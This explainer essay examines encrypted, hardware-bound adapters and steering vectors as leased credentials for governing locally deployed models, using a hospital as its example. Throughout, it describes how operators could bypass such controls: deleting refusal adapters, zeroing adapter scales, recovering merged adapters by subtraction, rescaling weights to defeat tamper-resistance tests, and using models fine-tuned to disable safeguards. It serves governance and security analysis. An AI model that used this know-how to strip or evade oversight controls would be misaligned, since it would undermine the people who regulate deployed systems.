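# Encrypted, hardware-bound model components as governance credentials for deployed AI

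## The proposal and the background it needs

Hardware-bound model components are a proposed way to govern AI models that run on machines their developer does not control. The developer splits the model in two and distributes most of it as usual to whoever will run it. The remaining piece, called the artifact, controls part of the model's behaviour. It is an encrypted file that opens only on approved hardware and works for a limited time, and whoever controls the keys can decline to renew it. The artifact serves as a licence, but unlike a paper licence, its expiry changes how the model behaves.

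Suppose a hospital runs a language model on its own servers to draft discharge letters and answer questions about drugs. The records it reads are not allowed to leave the building. Months later, the developer discovers that the model gives dangerous dosing advice for small children, or a regulator withdraws its approval. The developer or regulator now wants the model to stop running, or at least to stop giving that advice. With an ordinary local installation, they can only ask the hospital to do this. The proposal would also let them withhold a key needed to decrypt part of the model. How useful that is depends on what the hospital can still do with the files it keeps.

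### Why a hosted model does not need it

Most people who use a chatbot never have a copy of any part of the model. It runs on servers that the provider controls, and they send it text through a website or a programming interface. The provider can withdraw the model with a single decision.

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen staff, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company switched both models off for everyone late that same day. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks such measures, lists the order as ending on 30 June. Fable 5 then returned to general use, while Mythos 5 returned only for US organisations that the government had approved, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models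 after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). All of this happened on the provider's side of the interface, and customers did not have to return anything.

A hospital has reasons not to get its AI this way. Hanzlik, Salem and colleagues (2018) point out in *MLCapsule* that sending sensitive data to a provider's server is undesirable and sometimes illegal, and that some uses need a model that works offline. *DICOMPUTE* (2026), a framework for spreading AI computation across institutions, says private deployment may be the right permanent arrangement for highly sensitive information, even where an open market offers a lower price.

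The developer loses control of the files once they are on the hospital's disks. The hospital can then copy them, alter them and keep running them after the contract ends. Alteration matters as much as copying because many safeguards are in the model's own files, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that anyone who obtains those files could remove the safeguards.

The scheme also reduces the hospital's control over the model, which is what made running it locally attractive. *DICOMPUTE* counts foreign authentication and key escrow (leaving a key with an outside party) among the dependencies that weaken an institution's sovereignty over a model it hosts itself. A lease on the artifact is the same kind of dependency. A hospital might well accept it to get a model that the developer would otherwise offer only as a hosted service, but it is harder to see why anyone would accept it for a model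 they could download freely.

### What goes into the artifact

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, and running the model means doing arithmetic with them on the user's text. Developers usually train a general model first and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on narrower examples, such as discharge letters. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the original weights throughout the model, so the new behaviour isn't stored in a separate part of the file.

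An adapter gives it one. The original weights stay as they are and the change goes into a small file beside them. In the commonest kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a layer that used to turn its input *h* into *Wh* computes this instead:

*Wh* + λ*BAh*

*W* is the original table of weights, *A* and *B* are two thin tables that fine-tuning produces, and λ is a fixed scale. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *A* and *B* are each sixteen numbers wide on their short side, together they hold about 131,000, less than one per cent as many. Deleting *A* and *B*, or setting λ to zero, makes the layer compute *Wh* again, as it did before fine-tuning. Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, checked this on two models and found that setting λ to zero gave the same output, word fragment for word fragment,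 as switching the adapter off.

The base model is whatever weights the operator still has after removing the artifact. Removing it is easy, which can work against the issuer. If the adapter taught a capable model to refuse dosing questions, deleting it leaves the hospital with a model that answers them. An adapter like this is a restraint artifact, which limits or shapes what the base model can already do. Withholding it achieves little unless something else stops the base model from running alone. A capability artifact supplies an ability that the base model lacks. Anthropic's alignment researchers describe a kind of access it could serve, in which a vetted biosecurity lab gets a model with advanced virology, every other deployment leaves that out, and general performance is the same in both cases.

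An artifact can be a module, a vector or a short key instead of an adapter trained for a task. *LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) cuts a part out of the base model's weights and hides it in the adapter. Without the adapter, GPT-2, an early language model, only repeats the letter "a" and a quotation mark. The removal test checks by experiment whether a given artifact controls anything. It compares how the model behaves with the artifact in place, without it, and after somebody has tried to replace it.

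### From the developer's machine to the hospital's

The developer encrypts the artifact after making it. Encryption turns a file into what looks like noise, and a secret key, a long random number, turns it back. This protects a file on a disk or in transit, so someone who steals the disk cannot read the file. It does little against the hospital's system administrator, because the computer normally has to decrypt the weights into memory before using them, and the administrator can read the memory. Cryptographers have methods for computing on data without decrypting it, but one that Cai, An and colleagues (2025) timed in *Trustworthy and Controllable Professional Knowledge Utilization in Large Language Models* took 4,938 seconds for a request that an ordinary graphics processor (GPU) answered in 6.8.

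In practice, encryption in use relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area that the hardware isolates so that even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter what is inside. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* describes a design in which the weights are unencrypted only in protected processor and GPU memory.

The issuer still holds the decryption key and needs to confirm that whatever requests it is a TEE running the agreed software. Remote attestation provides the evidence. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, combines it with a fresh random challenge from the issuer so that nobody can replay an old answer, and signs the result with a key whose authority traces back to the chip's manufacturer. If the signature is valid and the fingerprint matches the one the issuer approved, the issuer sends the decryption key over a channel that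 ends inside the TEE. This process, called attested key release, ties the artifact to particular machines in a particular state.

The check can be strict enough to reject a server that nobody has attacked. Li and colleagues ran a public base model with a private adapter on rented Google servers. Before one run, an automatic update changed three entries in a server's boot menu. The hardware's security status was fully current, but the boot record no longer matched, so the verifier withheld the key. A hospital in that position would lose access to the artifact until somebody approved the new configuration.

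Once the key arrives, the hospital has a lease, which is permission that expires after a set time or number of queries unless the issuer renews it. When doctors query the model, the artifact does its share of the arithmetic inside the TEE. The issuer can try to revoke the lease early, but *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) observes that the machine's owner can block any stop signal. The issuer therefore has to rely mainly on expiry. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026) adds that revocation can cut off future keys and updates "but cannot recall weights already extracted".

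That limit follows from the kind of credential the artifact is. A password is a bearer credential, meaning it works for whoever holds it. *Locket* (2025), a method for locking individual features of a language model, avoids secret credentials because customers can share them. Other credentials work only if the holder can prove it is the right one. A passport has to match its holder's face, and attested key release works only if the machine's processor can sign the issuer's challenge.

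While the artifact is encrypted, using it requires proof, so the hospital gains nothing by copying the file. Once decrypted, an ordinary adapter is a bearer credential, and anyone who has it and the base model can run the two together on any suitable computer for as long as they like. The scheme therefore depends heavily on the decrypted version never leaving the TEE.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes signed certificates for high-risk AI systems. An authority can suspend or revoke a certificate, and insurers, regulators and operators can see when it does. A hospital using the system might lose its insurance cover if the certificate were revoked, but the model would keep answering questions as before.

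### Who holds what

In the hospital's case, the developer made the model, the hospital operates it, doctors use it and a regulator sets the conditions. The issuer is whoever controls the keys, and can therefore grant, renew or refuse the credential. That could be the developer, the regulator or a third body. *Resourced Authority: A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) defines the governing authority as the holder of the signing key that the hardware trusts. A regulator with statutory power but no key would have to order the developer to act, much as the Commerce Department did.

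NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes similar parties for commercial deployments. The model provider gets no access to the customer's infrastructure or data stores, the customer gets no access to readable weights, and a key-release authority applies the agreed policy. NVIDIA lists the data owner and the operator of the physical machines as separate parties, but the hospital is both. Its servers are in its own building, and NVIDIA's design does not protect against physical attacks or side channels, which are leaks through timing, power use and the like. A hospital is unlikely to attempt such attacks, but another operator with the same access and more to gain might.

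### Where the idea comes from

No single work seems to have proposed the full combination as a way to govern AI. The proposal combines several ideas, most of which were first developed to protect property.

The oldest is guarded offline deployment, which Hanzlik and colleagues worked out in 2018. They wanted a customer to run a provider's model locally and learn no more about it than a paying user of the hosted version would. The customer downloads a program, which they may inspect, and starts it inside SGX, Intel's TEE at the time. The hardware produces an attestation and a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only that protected program can read. The provider checks the attestation and sends the weights encrypted with that key. The program then seals the weights, meaning it encrypts them again under a key that only the same program on the same processor can derive,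 and stores them on the customer's ordinary disk. After that, the customer can use the model offline. The program counts queries and stops the service when the paid allowance runs out.

Hanzlik and colleagues proved that this arrangement reveals no more than hosted access does, provided that the encryption holds and nobody can forge an attestation. The second condition was already in doubt because of what they called a "devastating attack" on the current generation of SGX, which they said should not be used. A customer could also defeat the counter by restoring an older copy of the sealed file with a lower count, unless additional hardware or software prevented that. The arrangement slowed computation moderately, increasing one image classifier's running time from 736 to 1,145 milliseconds.

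The basic version has no connection to the provider after set-up, so the provider can let an allowance run out but cannot end it early. This is a gap for governance, though the designers had no reason to worry about it. They also sketched a variant in which the provider signs a digest of each query, which restores control but prevents offline use.

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, and the start-up Mithril Security built a demonstration in which a model's owner can withdraw access to it. Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* describes a "custodian" who owns a model and a "borrower" who runs it without being trusted with the weights. The borrower's TEE starts without the model, and the custodian sends it only after the TEE contacts the custodian's server and passes attestation. The demonstration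 used COVIDNet, a medical model. Before each query, the TEE checks with the custodian's server whether the user has any allowance left. To switch the model off, the custodian shuts down that server, and every later query fails.

The model needs the custodian's approval for each query, so the custodian can switch it off by withholding approval, and a borrower cannot prevent this by unplugging the network cable. This dependence would be a serious drawback for a hospital, which would lose its model whenever the custodian's server crashed. Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) acknowledges that the demonstration was not necessarily deployable, because it ran on ordinary processors and some hardware attacks still needed an answer. It suggests a political use, in which the United States might lease advanced models to allied countries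 while keeping the model secret from the ally and the ally's data confidential.

Proposals to govern computing hardware include the same idea. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) lists rules that future AI chips might enforce, including one that weights be encrypted so that only specific approved devices can use them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes giving the keys to an oversight body, an arrangement it calls model locking.

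All of these protect a whole model. The original argument for protecting only a small part was speed. Cai and colleagues measured 68 seconds for a request to a small language model that ran entirely in a CPU's TEE, compared with 6.8 seconds on an unprotected GPU. When they put only the adapter in the TEE and left the base model on the GPU, the request took 9.9 seconds. That argument is weaker now that GPUs have protected modes. Li and colleagues ran a model with eight billion weights at about 72 tokens a second on an NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode, and at 2 tokens a second on a protected CPU.

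Two other reasons have held up better. First, an issuer can withdraw a single function and leave the rest running, so the hospital might lose the dosing advice but keep the discharge letters. Second, *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) argues that hardware protection ends once a model has left the hardware, so the model should contain its own lock. If a base model doesn't work without its artifact, a thief who copies only the base model can't use it.

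PKUS, a system built by Cai and colleagues, comes closest to the whole proposal. A firm with specialist knowledge trains an adapter on its own machines, checks the attestation of a TEE at the company that hosts the base model, and sends the adapter there in encrypted form. A policy inside the TEE specifies which clients may use the adapter and sets an expiry date or a limit on requests. When the firm revokes the adapter, the TEE erases it and returns a signed confirmation. PKUS has a commercial purpose, which is to let owners of knowledge rent it out without giving it away, and is not designed to govern a model's behavior.

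Its results give a first indication of what an operator loses. GPT-2 Large classified film reviews as favourable or unfavourable with 49.6 per cent accuracy without fine-tuning, which is about chance, and 93.8 per cent with the protected adapter. But an ordinary unprotected LoRA adapter, trained on the same public collection of reviews, scored 93.9 per cent. An operator who lost the lease could download the reviews and train a replacement.

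## What separates a control from a removable add-on

The film-review adapter was well protected but easy to replace. Whether an artifact controls anything therefore depends on how well it is protected, what the base model can do without it, what a substitute costs, and how badly the operator wants one.

### The operator as adversary

The issuer wants to constrain the machine's owner, whereas most computer security protects the owner from other people. The operator has the base model on disk in readable form, administers the server and, in the hospital's case, owns the building. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* sorts attackers into four profiles: those who can only send inputs and read outputs, those who control the software around the protected area, those who hold the device and can read its storage and measure its power use, and those with a laboratory that can open the chip and probe it.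 An ordinary hospital has all of these capabilities except the laboratory on the day of installation.

Operators use that access differently depending on their motives. A careless operator restores the base model from a backup and forgets the adapter. A commercially motivated one wants to keep using the model without paying or reporting. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, expects such firms to attack mainly through software, for instance by exploiting weak firmware or a flaw in the licence check. Well-funded non-state groups can buy equipment that reads secrets from a chip's power use or disrupts its voltage at the right moment. States have laboratories that can edit circuits, and *AI Security Priorities* warns that TEEs were not built to withstand sustained attack at that level.

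Ansari sees some protection in scale, since even a state could hardly edit thousands of chips one at a time. Petrie (2025) relies on the same idea in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. His proposed chip lock aims to stop unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, mainly by an adversary such as a secret project with a billion dollars. Scale protects chips because unlocking one gives an attacker the use of only that chip, but it doesn't protect artifacts, since one readable copy of an adapter works on every machine that holds the base model.

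### The removal test

The removal test measures what the operator can still do with the model once the artifact is gone. The tester picks a set of harmful tasks that the issuer wants to prevent and a set of useful tasks that the operator has good reason to want. The model attempts both sets with its artifact, then without it, and then again after somebody has spent a stated budget on replacing it. The test includes useful tasks because a model that had stopped working altogether would look perfectly safe if it were tested only on harmful ones.

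The invented scores below are for a refusal adapter on a capable model and a virology adapter on a model that knows little virology.

| | With artifact | Without it | After replacement budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal adapter: harmful requests answered | 4% | 82% | no replacement needed |
| Refusal adapter: useful tasks completed | 90% | 91% | no replacement needed |
| Virology adapter: harmful tasks completed | 64% | 6% | 41% |
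| Virology adapter: useful tasks completed | 85% | 20% | 62% |

An operator that removes the virology adapter loses a capability, but one that removes the refusal adapter gets a less restricted model without giving anything up. Revoking an adapter has the same effect on the model as removing it, so an issuer that punished a hospital by declining to renew its refusal adapter would be switching off its own safeguard.

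To stop the operator from running the base model alone, the issuer could hide a necessary part of the weights in the restraint artifact, as LoREnc does. Another option is hardware that runs the model only when the artifact is present. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes, among other uses, a chip that runs a model only with particular safeguards in place. Ansari classes such hardware as still needing research and development.

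The third measurement estimates the data, compute, skill and time an operator needs to regain the missing function without the artifact. Researchers have not agreed on a unit for this. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists tokens of text, training steps, compute and effort among the measures in use. Large step counts can mislead because, according to the same paper, thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports a model that resisted 10,000 steps and calls even this "not a very large amount", though it suggests that good training data may be harder to get than compute. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether data is harder to get.

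Someone other than the developer should test the artifact. According to Casper and colleagues, developers of tamper-resistant models often report that their models withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, while outside testers have needed at most several hundred training steps to break them. The tester should also be free to use attacks that require no training. For example, a user can get answers about biological threats from a model that lacks that knowledge by pasting in a textbook or scientific paper that contains the answers.

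A measurement of tamper resistance holds only for the attack used to produce it. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of a model, one of them trained on data filtered to exclude certain dangerous biology. The filtered version seemed slower to learn that material. After 293 training updates, it scored 58.5 per cent on the questions used to train it, against 68.9 per cent for the unfiltered version. The researchers then multiplied one group of the filtered model's weights by eight and divided a matching group by eight, which leaves the model's answers unchanged but alters how quickly training adjusts different weights. With this change, the filtered version reached 69.3 per cent. On questions held back from training, it still scored lower than the unfiltered version, 54.0 against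 60.0 per cent, but the gap was less than half its earlier size. The rescaling required one pass over the weights and no extra data.

A successful attack therefore sets an upper limit on the rebuild cost, but the issuer learns little from a failed one. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, made the same complaint about the "tiger teams" that the US military paid to break into its computers. He wrote that if a team failed, the security of the system was still unknown.

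### Three conditions from 1972

Anderson's panel was working for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The threat was a malicious user who had a legitimate account and could write and run any program. The panel proposed a component called a reference monitor. Every time a program tries to reach data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the program's user may do.

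The monitor had to be tamperproof, because a check that the user can alter is worthless. It also had to run on every access. Any program that could skip it became part of the security apparatus and had to meet the same standard. The monitor also had to be small enough to analyze and test completely, since otherwise nobody could know that it worked correctly and always ran.

The panel applied these conditions to a Honeywell computer. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but mostly suspended that check while the operating system acted for the program. Treating the operating system as the monitor did not help. With its supporting software, it had 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, too many to verify, and testers had already broken into it several times. The panel concluded that nobody could make such a system secure by adding protection afterwards.

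The Next Web's opinion piece *Aligning the model was never going to govern it* finds that a whole frontier model fails all of the conditions. Text the model reads can override its instructions, the model is unreliable as a gate, and nobody can audit its billions of weights. The piece recommends a small policy engine outside the model that approves or refuses each action. That is sensible advice for a company that wants to control its own AI agents, but the engine does not constrain the company itself. Casper and colleagues note that anyone who holds a model can trivially disable the filters around it.

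A separate, sealed artifact does better, but whether it is tamperproof depends on the attacker. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) uses "tamperproof" for measures that make tampering impossible within the abilities and budget of any relevant attacker, so the same TEE might be tamperproof against a hospital but not against a state. The base model outside the TEE has no such protection.

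An adapter meets the requirement to run every time only if the software adds the adapter's output, *BAh*, to the base layer's output, *Wh*, for every token. On the operator's server, the operator chooses the software and can leave out that step. Anderson's reference monitor could not be bypassed this way because it was the only route to the data. An artifact is in the same position only if the base model cannot do the job without it.

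An adapter is a small file, but its effect is hard to verify because it depends on all the other weights, and nobody can check every case. The code that releases the key and counts down the lease could be small enough to verify. An auditor might then establish exactly when that code releases the key, but could still only sample what the model does afterwards.

Anderson also assumed that the reference monitor would have reliable user identification, protected communications and a physically secure machine, conditions that the hospital's case does not supply. The Air Force owned its computers and wanted the monitor to work, whereas a hospital may prefer that the lease check fail.

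### What the credential needs

Most of the properties a credential needs follow from the panel's conditions. The artifact must take part in every use that matters. This requires *necessity*, meaning that the base model performs much worse without the artifact on the tasks the issuer wants to control. It also requires that there be *no bypass*, such as an unprotected older release or another model that does the same work. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* distinguishes attackers who copy a locked model, those who recover usable weights, and those who keep querying the device. A lock can stop attackers who only copy the model without stopping the other two groups.

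Tamper resistance has to cover substitution as well as alteration, since an operator who cannot change the sealed file may be able to train a replacement. *Costly replacement* is therefore a requirement. *Secrecy in use* is another, for a reason that did not apply to older credentials. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, describe an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to some object. An artifact is both the ticket and part of the object, so anyone who reads it while it is running no longer needs permission. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* treats hardware protection and locks inside the model as complementary layers, but an operator holds both the base model and the sealed artifact, so the TEE has to keep the artifact secret while it runs.

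To be verifiable, the credential needs a *link to tested behaviour*. It has to identify the artifact and base model that were tested together, because results for an adapter on one base model don't establish what it does on an altered one.

The remaining properties arise because an issuer grants this permission and may want to withdraw it. *Freshness* means that the permission reflects the issuer's current decision. One of Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles, which Levchenko (2017) reproduces in *Principles*, is to check every access and be sceptical of designs that save time by reusing an earlier answer. A lease reuses an earlier answer so that the hospital can work offline, and the issuer accepts that this answer may be out of date for a while.

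*Safe failure* is harder to settle. Saltzer and Schroeder advise refusing access by default, partly because people quickly notice when access is wrongly refused but may not notice when it is wrongly granted. That advice suits secret files but is questionable on a hospital ward. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* warns that interrupting a heart monitor can do as much harm as an attack, and that an attacker may be able to shut the device down by setting off a tamper alarm. The designers have to decide in advance what the model may still do when it cannot renew its lease.

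Finally, the control needs an *accountable issuer*. *Resourced Authority* considers giving the key to a regulator, an escrow agent, or a group of stakeholder representatives, a set number of whom must agree, and treats the choice of key holder as a basic trust assumption. The issuer should have to answer for wrongful refusals as well as wrongful renewals.

### Authorisation before useful output

*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) sets a stricter standard than a lease. The name stands for open-access, monetizable and loyal. Users would download a model and run it locally, but its owner would still authorise and charge for each use. A loyal model gives good output only after it receives valid permission, so enforcement doesn't have to wait for a lawsuit. This must hold even when the user can see every weight and follow every step of the calculation.

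For each input *x*, the user sends the owner a digest of it and receives a token *pₓ*, which the owner makes with a secret key. If *M* is the original model, *M*′ the version that users download and *d* a measure of how far apart two outputs are, the requirements are:

*d*(*M*′(*x*, *pₓ*), *M*(*x*)) ≤ ε₁ with a valid token

*d*(*M*′(*x*, *p*), *M*(*x*)) > ε₂ with any invalid token *p*

where ε₂ is larger than ε₁. These lines correspond roughly to the removal test's measurements with and without the artifact. In place of a replacement budget, Cheng and colleagues define two contests. An attacker with all the weights and *N* authorised answers tries either to build a standalone model that matches *M* on a new input, or to forge a token for that input.

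In the obvious design, a program checks the token and runs *M* only if the token is valid, but a user who can read the program will find that check and delete it. An adapter that the operator can switch off has the same weakness. Cheng and colleagues therefore want the check built into the model's arithmetic so that removing it is as hard as retraining the model.

They prove that perfect protection is impossible against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised queries. A loyal model does exist in principle if a very strong way of scrambling programs, called indistinguishability obfuscation, works for the models in question. Their third theorem concerns ordinary customers. To prevent copying, the owner must keep the number of authorised answers below a limit of the form

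*N* < *c*(*D* + log(1/δ))/ε²

Here *D* measures the complexity of the family of models that the attacker searches, ε is the error the attacker will accept, δ is the attacker's chance of failing and *c* is a constant. If *D* is large, an attacker who will accept twice the error needs about a quarter as many answers. The theorem assumes random samples and a family that contains the original model, so it is more useful for showing how the number of answers needed changes than for setting actual limits. Still, it gives issuers a reason to cap queries as well as time, because a hospital that keeps a year of the model's answers can use them as training data for a replacement adapter.

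None of the practical designs fully prevents unlicensed use. Scrambling the software adds little overhead but comes with no proof of security, and gating the model with a trusted execution environment (TEE) requires trusting the hardware. Computing on encrypted data is provably secure but often slows the model by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. OML 1.0, the version Cheng and colleagues built, only detects unlicensed use after it happens. They train secret questions and answers into the model, and inspectors put the questions to public services. If a service gives a correct secret answer with no matching record of authorisation, its use is shown to be unlicensed and the operator loses a deposit.

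If an operator leaves a fraction α of queries unauthorised, at least one of *n* independent probes will detect it with probability 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ. If 5 per cent of queries are unauthorised, a hundred probes have a 99.4 per cent chance of detecting it. But inspectors can only probe a service they can reach, and a model on a hospital's internal network is not open to the public.

### When bypass pays

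For an operator that weighs costs, bypassing the artifact is worthwhile when

*R* + *pF* < *V*

where *R* is the rebuild cost, *p* the chance of getting caught, *F* the penalty and *V* the value of unlicensed use. If stealing the artifact or buying a stolen copy is cheaper than rebuilding it, that price replaces *R*.

Suppose a chain of clinics has lost its lease on a diagnostic adapter. A year of unlicensed use would be worth $200,000 to the chain. It expects a 10 per cent chance of getting caught and a $500,000 penalty if caught, so the expected penalty is $50,000.

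| Rebuild cost | Rebuild cost plus expected penalty | Does bypass pay? |
|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | $450,000 | No |
| $160,000 | $210,000 | No, narrowly |
| $100,000 | $150,000 | Yes |
| $50 | $50,050 | Yes |

The answer changes at a rebuild cost of $150,000. At a cost of $50, the artifact contributes almost nothing to deterrence, so the authorities would have to raise the chance of detection to about 40 per cent or the penalty to about $2 million to deter the clinics.

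Rebuild costs also tend to fall after release. Ansari describes how better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability. Operators can also share the expense. If twenty of them split a $400,000 replacement, each pays $20,000. For restraint artifacts, somebody has often done the work already. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, so an operator with no relevant skill may only need to find and download one.

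The inequality is of little use for predicting what a careless operator will do, since that operator isn't calculating anything. A state-backed operator may value the model very highly and have no reason to fear a fine, in which case only the rebuild cost would deter it.

Defenders of imperfect controls reply that most operators are neither spies nor experts. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards from open models, although highly motivated malicious users remain a concern. Under Ansari's proposed standard, cheating should cost companies and non-state groups more than complying, while a state that attacks its own chips should leave traces that inspectors can find later, much as nuclear inspections aim to detect cheating. An expired lease also makes it harder to excuse a violation as an oversight, for example when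 a clinic trains a substitute adapter a week after losing its permission.

This reply has merit, but some attacks are more likely than others to leave evidence. Drilling into a sealed chip may leave a mark, but setting λ to zero in software or training a new adapter on a different computer leaves none on the hardware. To detect those changes, an inspector would need access to the running service or its logs. A licensed hospital might have to grant that access, but a private firm in a permissive country would not. Casper and colleagues expect hardware locking to help safety only in niche applications at best, and the most promising of these seem to be regulated operators that already accept inspections.

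## Artifacts that restrain or shape a capable model

A regulator inspecting hospitals would usually encounter models that are already capable. For example, a hospital's model can answer many questions about drugs, and the regulator wants it to stop answering one kind. A developer can put that restraint in a very small file that is easy to send and seal. But the file can be small only because the base model already has most of the necessary capabilities, and the hospital keeps the base model.

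### The arithmetic of an adapter

LoRA stores a change in behaviour as a correction to a table of weights:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

An adapter of rank *r* (the length of the short side of *A* and *B*) adds 2*r*/*d* times as many numbers as a square table of width *d* holds. At width 4,096 and rank 16, the adapter adds 131,072 numbers, or 0.78 per cent of the number in the table. At the same rank, this percentage is smaller in a wider model.

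*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) starts training with *B* at zero, so the model at first behaves exactly as before. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, using rank 4 and adapting only two of the tables in each layer cut the file for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A developer that found the dosing fault could therefore send hospitals a small correction instead of a whole new model.

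Some useful corrections are far smaller. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, improved a seven-billion-weight model's school mathematics by training 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Their method breaks each table *W* into its strongest directions, *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, and then computes

*W*′ = *W* + *U*Σ(*v*₁*P*₁ + *v*₂*P*₂ + …)*V*ᵀ

where the *P* tables are random and fixed. Training sets only the numbers *v*, which many layers can share. Accuracy rose from 76 to 91 per cent. (Elsewhere the same paper gives the untrained model 88.2 per cent, a figure from earlier work, which would make the gain much smaller.) The training method mattered a great deal. Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. When they gave the model worked solutions to copy instead, the same 13 numbers got it only to 83 per cent.

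Larger models needed smaller corrections. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer answers. They tested only mathematics, and the model may have seen similar problems in earlier training.

Thirteen 16-bit numbers make 208 bits, too many to guess blindly. But unlike a password, an adapter works almost as well when its values are slightly off, so training can improve them step by step. An operator with the base model and the same 7,500 public practice problems could train their own 13 numbers.

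### What merging does

A company can keep an adapter separate from the model's weights or merge it into them. Hu and colleagues recommend adding the adapter's update, *BA*, to the original weights, *W*, and storing the result before deployment, because the merged model runs as fast as the original. They also point out that subtracting *BA* recovers *W*, so the company can swap one adapter for another.

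Merging is awkward for a credential because it leaves no separate file for an expired lease to disable. It can also expose an adapter that the issuer had sealed. The operator already has *W*, so if the merged table *W*′ is ever in memory that the operator can read, they can compute *W*′ − *W* to recover *BA*, apart from rounding errors. To prevent this, either the adapter has to stay unmerged inside the TEE, or the whole merged model has to be inside it.

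Keeping an adapter separate from the base model's weights requires extra arithmetic for every token, but it also has commercial uses. *Tina* presents this separation as a way to turn reasoning behaviour on and off without storing several full models. *S-LoRA* (2023) serves thousands of adapters over one shared base model, so a provider can give each customer a different version of the model from the same machine.

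### Steering vectors

A developer can also change behaviour without correcting any weights. For each word fragment, a language model passes a long list of numbers from layer to layer, and this list is the model's internal state. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which the software adds to the state while the model runs:

*h* → *h* + α*v*

Here *h* is the state at some layer, *v* is the vector and α sets its strength. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes adding such a vector as the usual way to control a model whose weights stay fixed. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) used this method to make text less toxic and change its sentiment.

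A steering vector adds the same numbers whatever the user has typed, whereas the LoRA correction *BAh* depends on the input. The vector is also smaller. In a layer 4,096 numbers wide, it has 4,096 numbers, one thirty-second as many as a rank-16 adapter for a single weight table.

Fixed steering vectors can reproduce much of the effect of training. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) compared them with reinforcement learning on models that generate images and video. On one video model, the vectors recovered 111.9 per cent of the improvement from full training, against 69.7 per cent for a LoRA adapter of the same size. On three other models, there was no clear difference between vectors and adapters. The vectors fell short when training had taught a model to draw a subject it could not draw before. So a vector seems able to select or strengthen what a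 model already does, but is poorly suited to adding something new. None of these were language models, so the results are only suggestive for text.

### An assistant in half a megabyte

*Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models*, a post on the LessWrong forum, describes an attempt to store a much broader behaviour, acting as an assistant, in vectors. The experimenter used Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with four billion weights that continues whatever text it receives. Developers normally turn such a model into an assistant with further training. The experimenter instead kept all the weights fixed and trained one vector for each of the 36 layers, about 92,000 numbers in total. Some runs used three vectors per layer, or about 276,000 numbers, which take up roughly 550 kilobytes at two bytes each.

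The 11 training runs each used between 100 and 20,000 conversations from a public collection, and each took between 15 minutes and about three hours on a gaming graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory. Two runs produced gibberish and went no further. For the other nine, a second language model graded conversations on 25 tasks for whether the model followed instructions, was helpful, stayed coherent and ended its replies properly.

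The vectors worked surprisingly well. The model answered questions, referred to itself as an AI assistant and approached the score of the official assistant version. Its main weakness was failing to stop at the end of its turn. With one of the better sets of vectors, at 1.5 times the trained strength, it typically completed six to eight exchanges before it started writing the user's side of the conversation too. At about three times the trained strength it tended to answer in Spanish, and above about four times it stopped immediately.

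These results come from one small model and a short, homemade test. The experimenter's impressions did not always match the grades. Memory limits restricted the training text to short passages, and the conversations in the collection were sorted in a way that made runs of different sizes hard to compare. The test did not measure refusal of harmful requests, so it provides little evidence about whether a vector could hold a safety policy. Still, a component of about half a megabyte was enough to turn a text generator into a usable assistant.

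A component like this is in one respect a better credential than a refusal adapter, because the operator has a reason to keep it. A model that merely continues text is not much use on a ward, whereas an operator may be glad to lose a refusal adapter. But the operator could make a replacement in an afternoon with public data and a gaming graphics card, so an issuer who leased out the vectors and then withdrew them could inconvenience a hospital for only about a day.

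### Locket

Refusal behavior can also be stored in an adapter. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) treats safety as a subject like law or medicine and trains a plug-in adapter for it. In *CLEAR* (2026), a gate estimates how risky each prompt is and sets the strength of a safety adapter accordingly, so harmless questions get answers close to those of the unmodified model.

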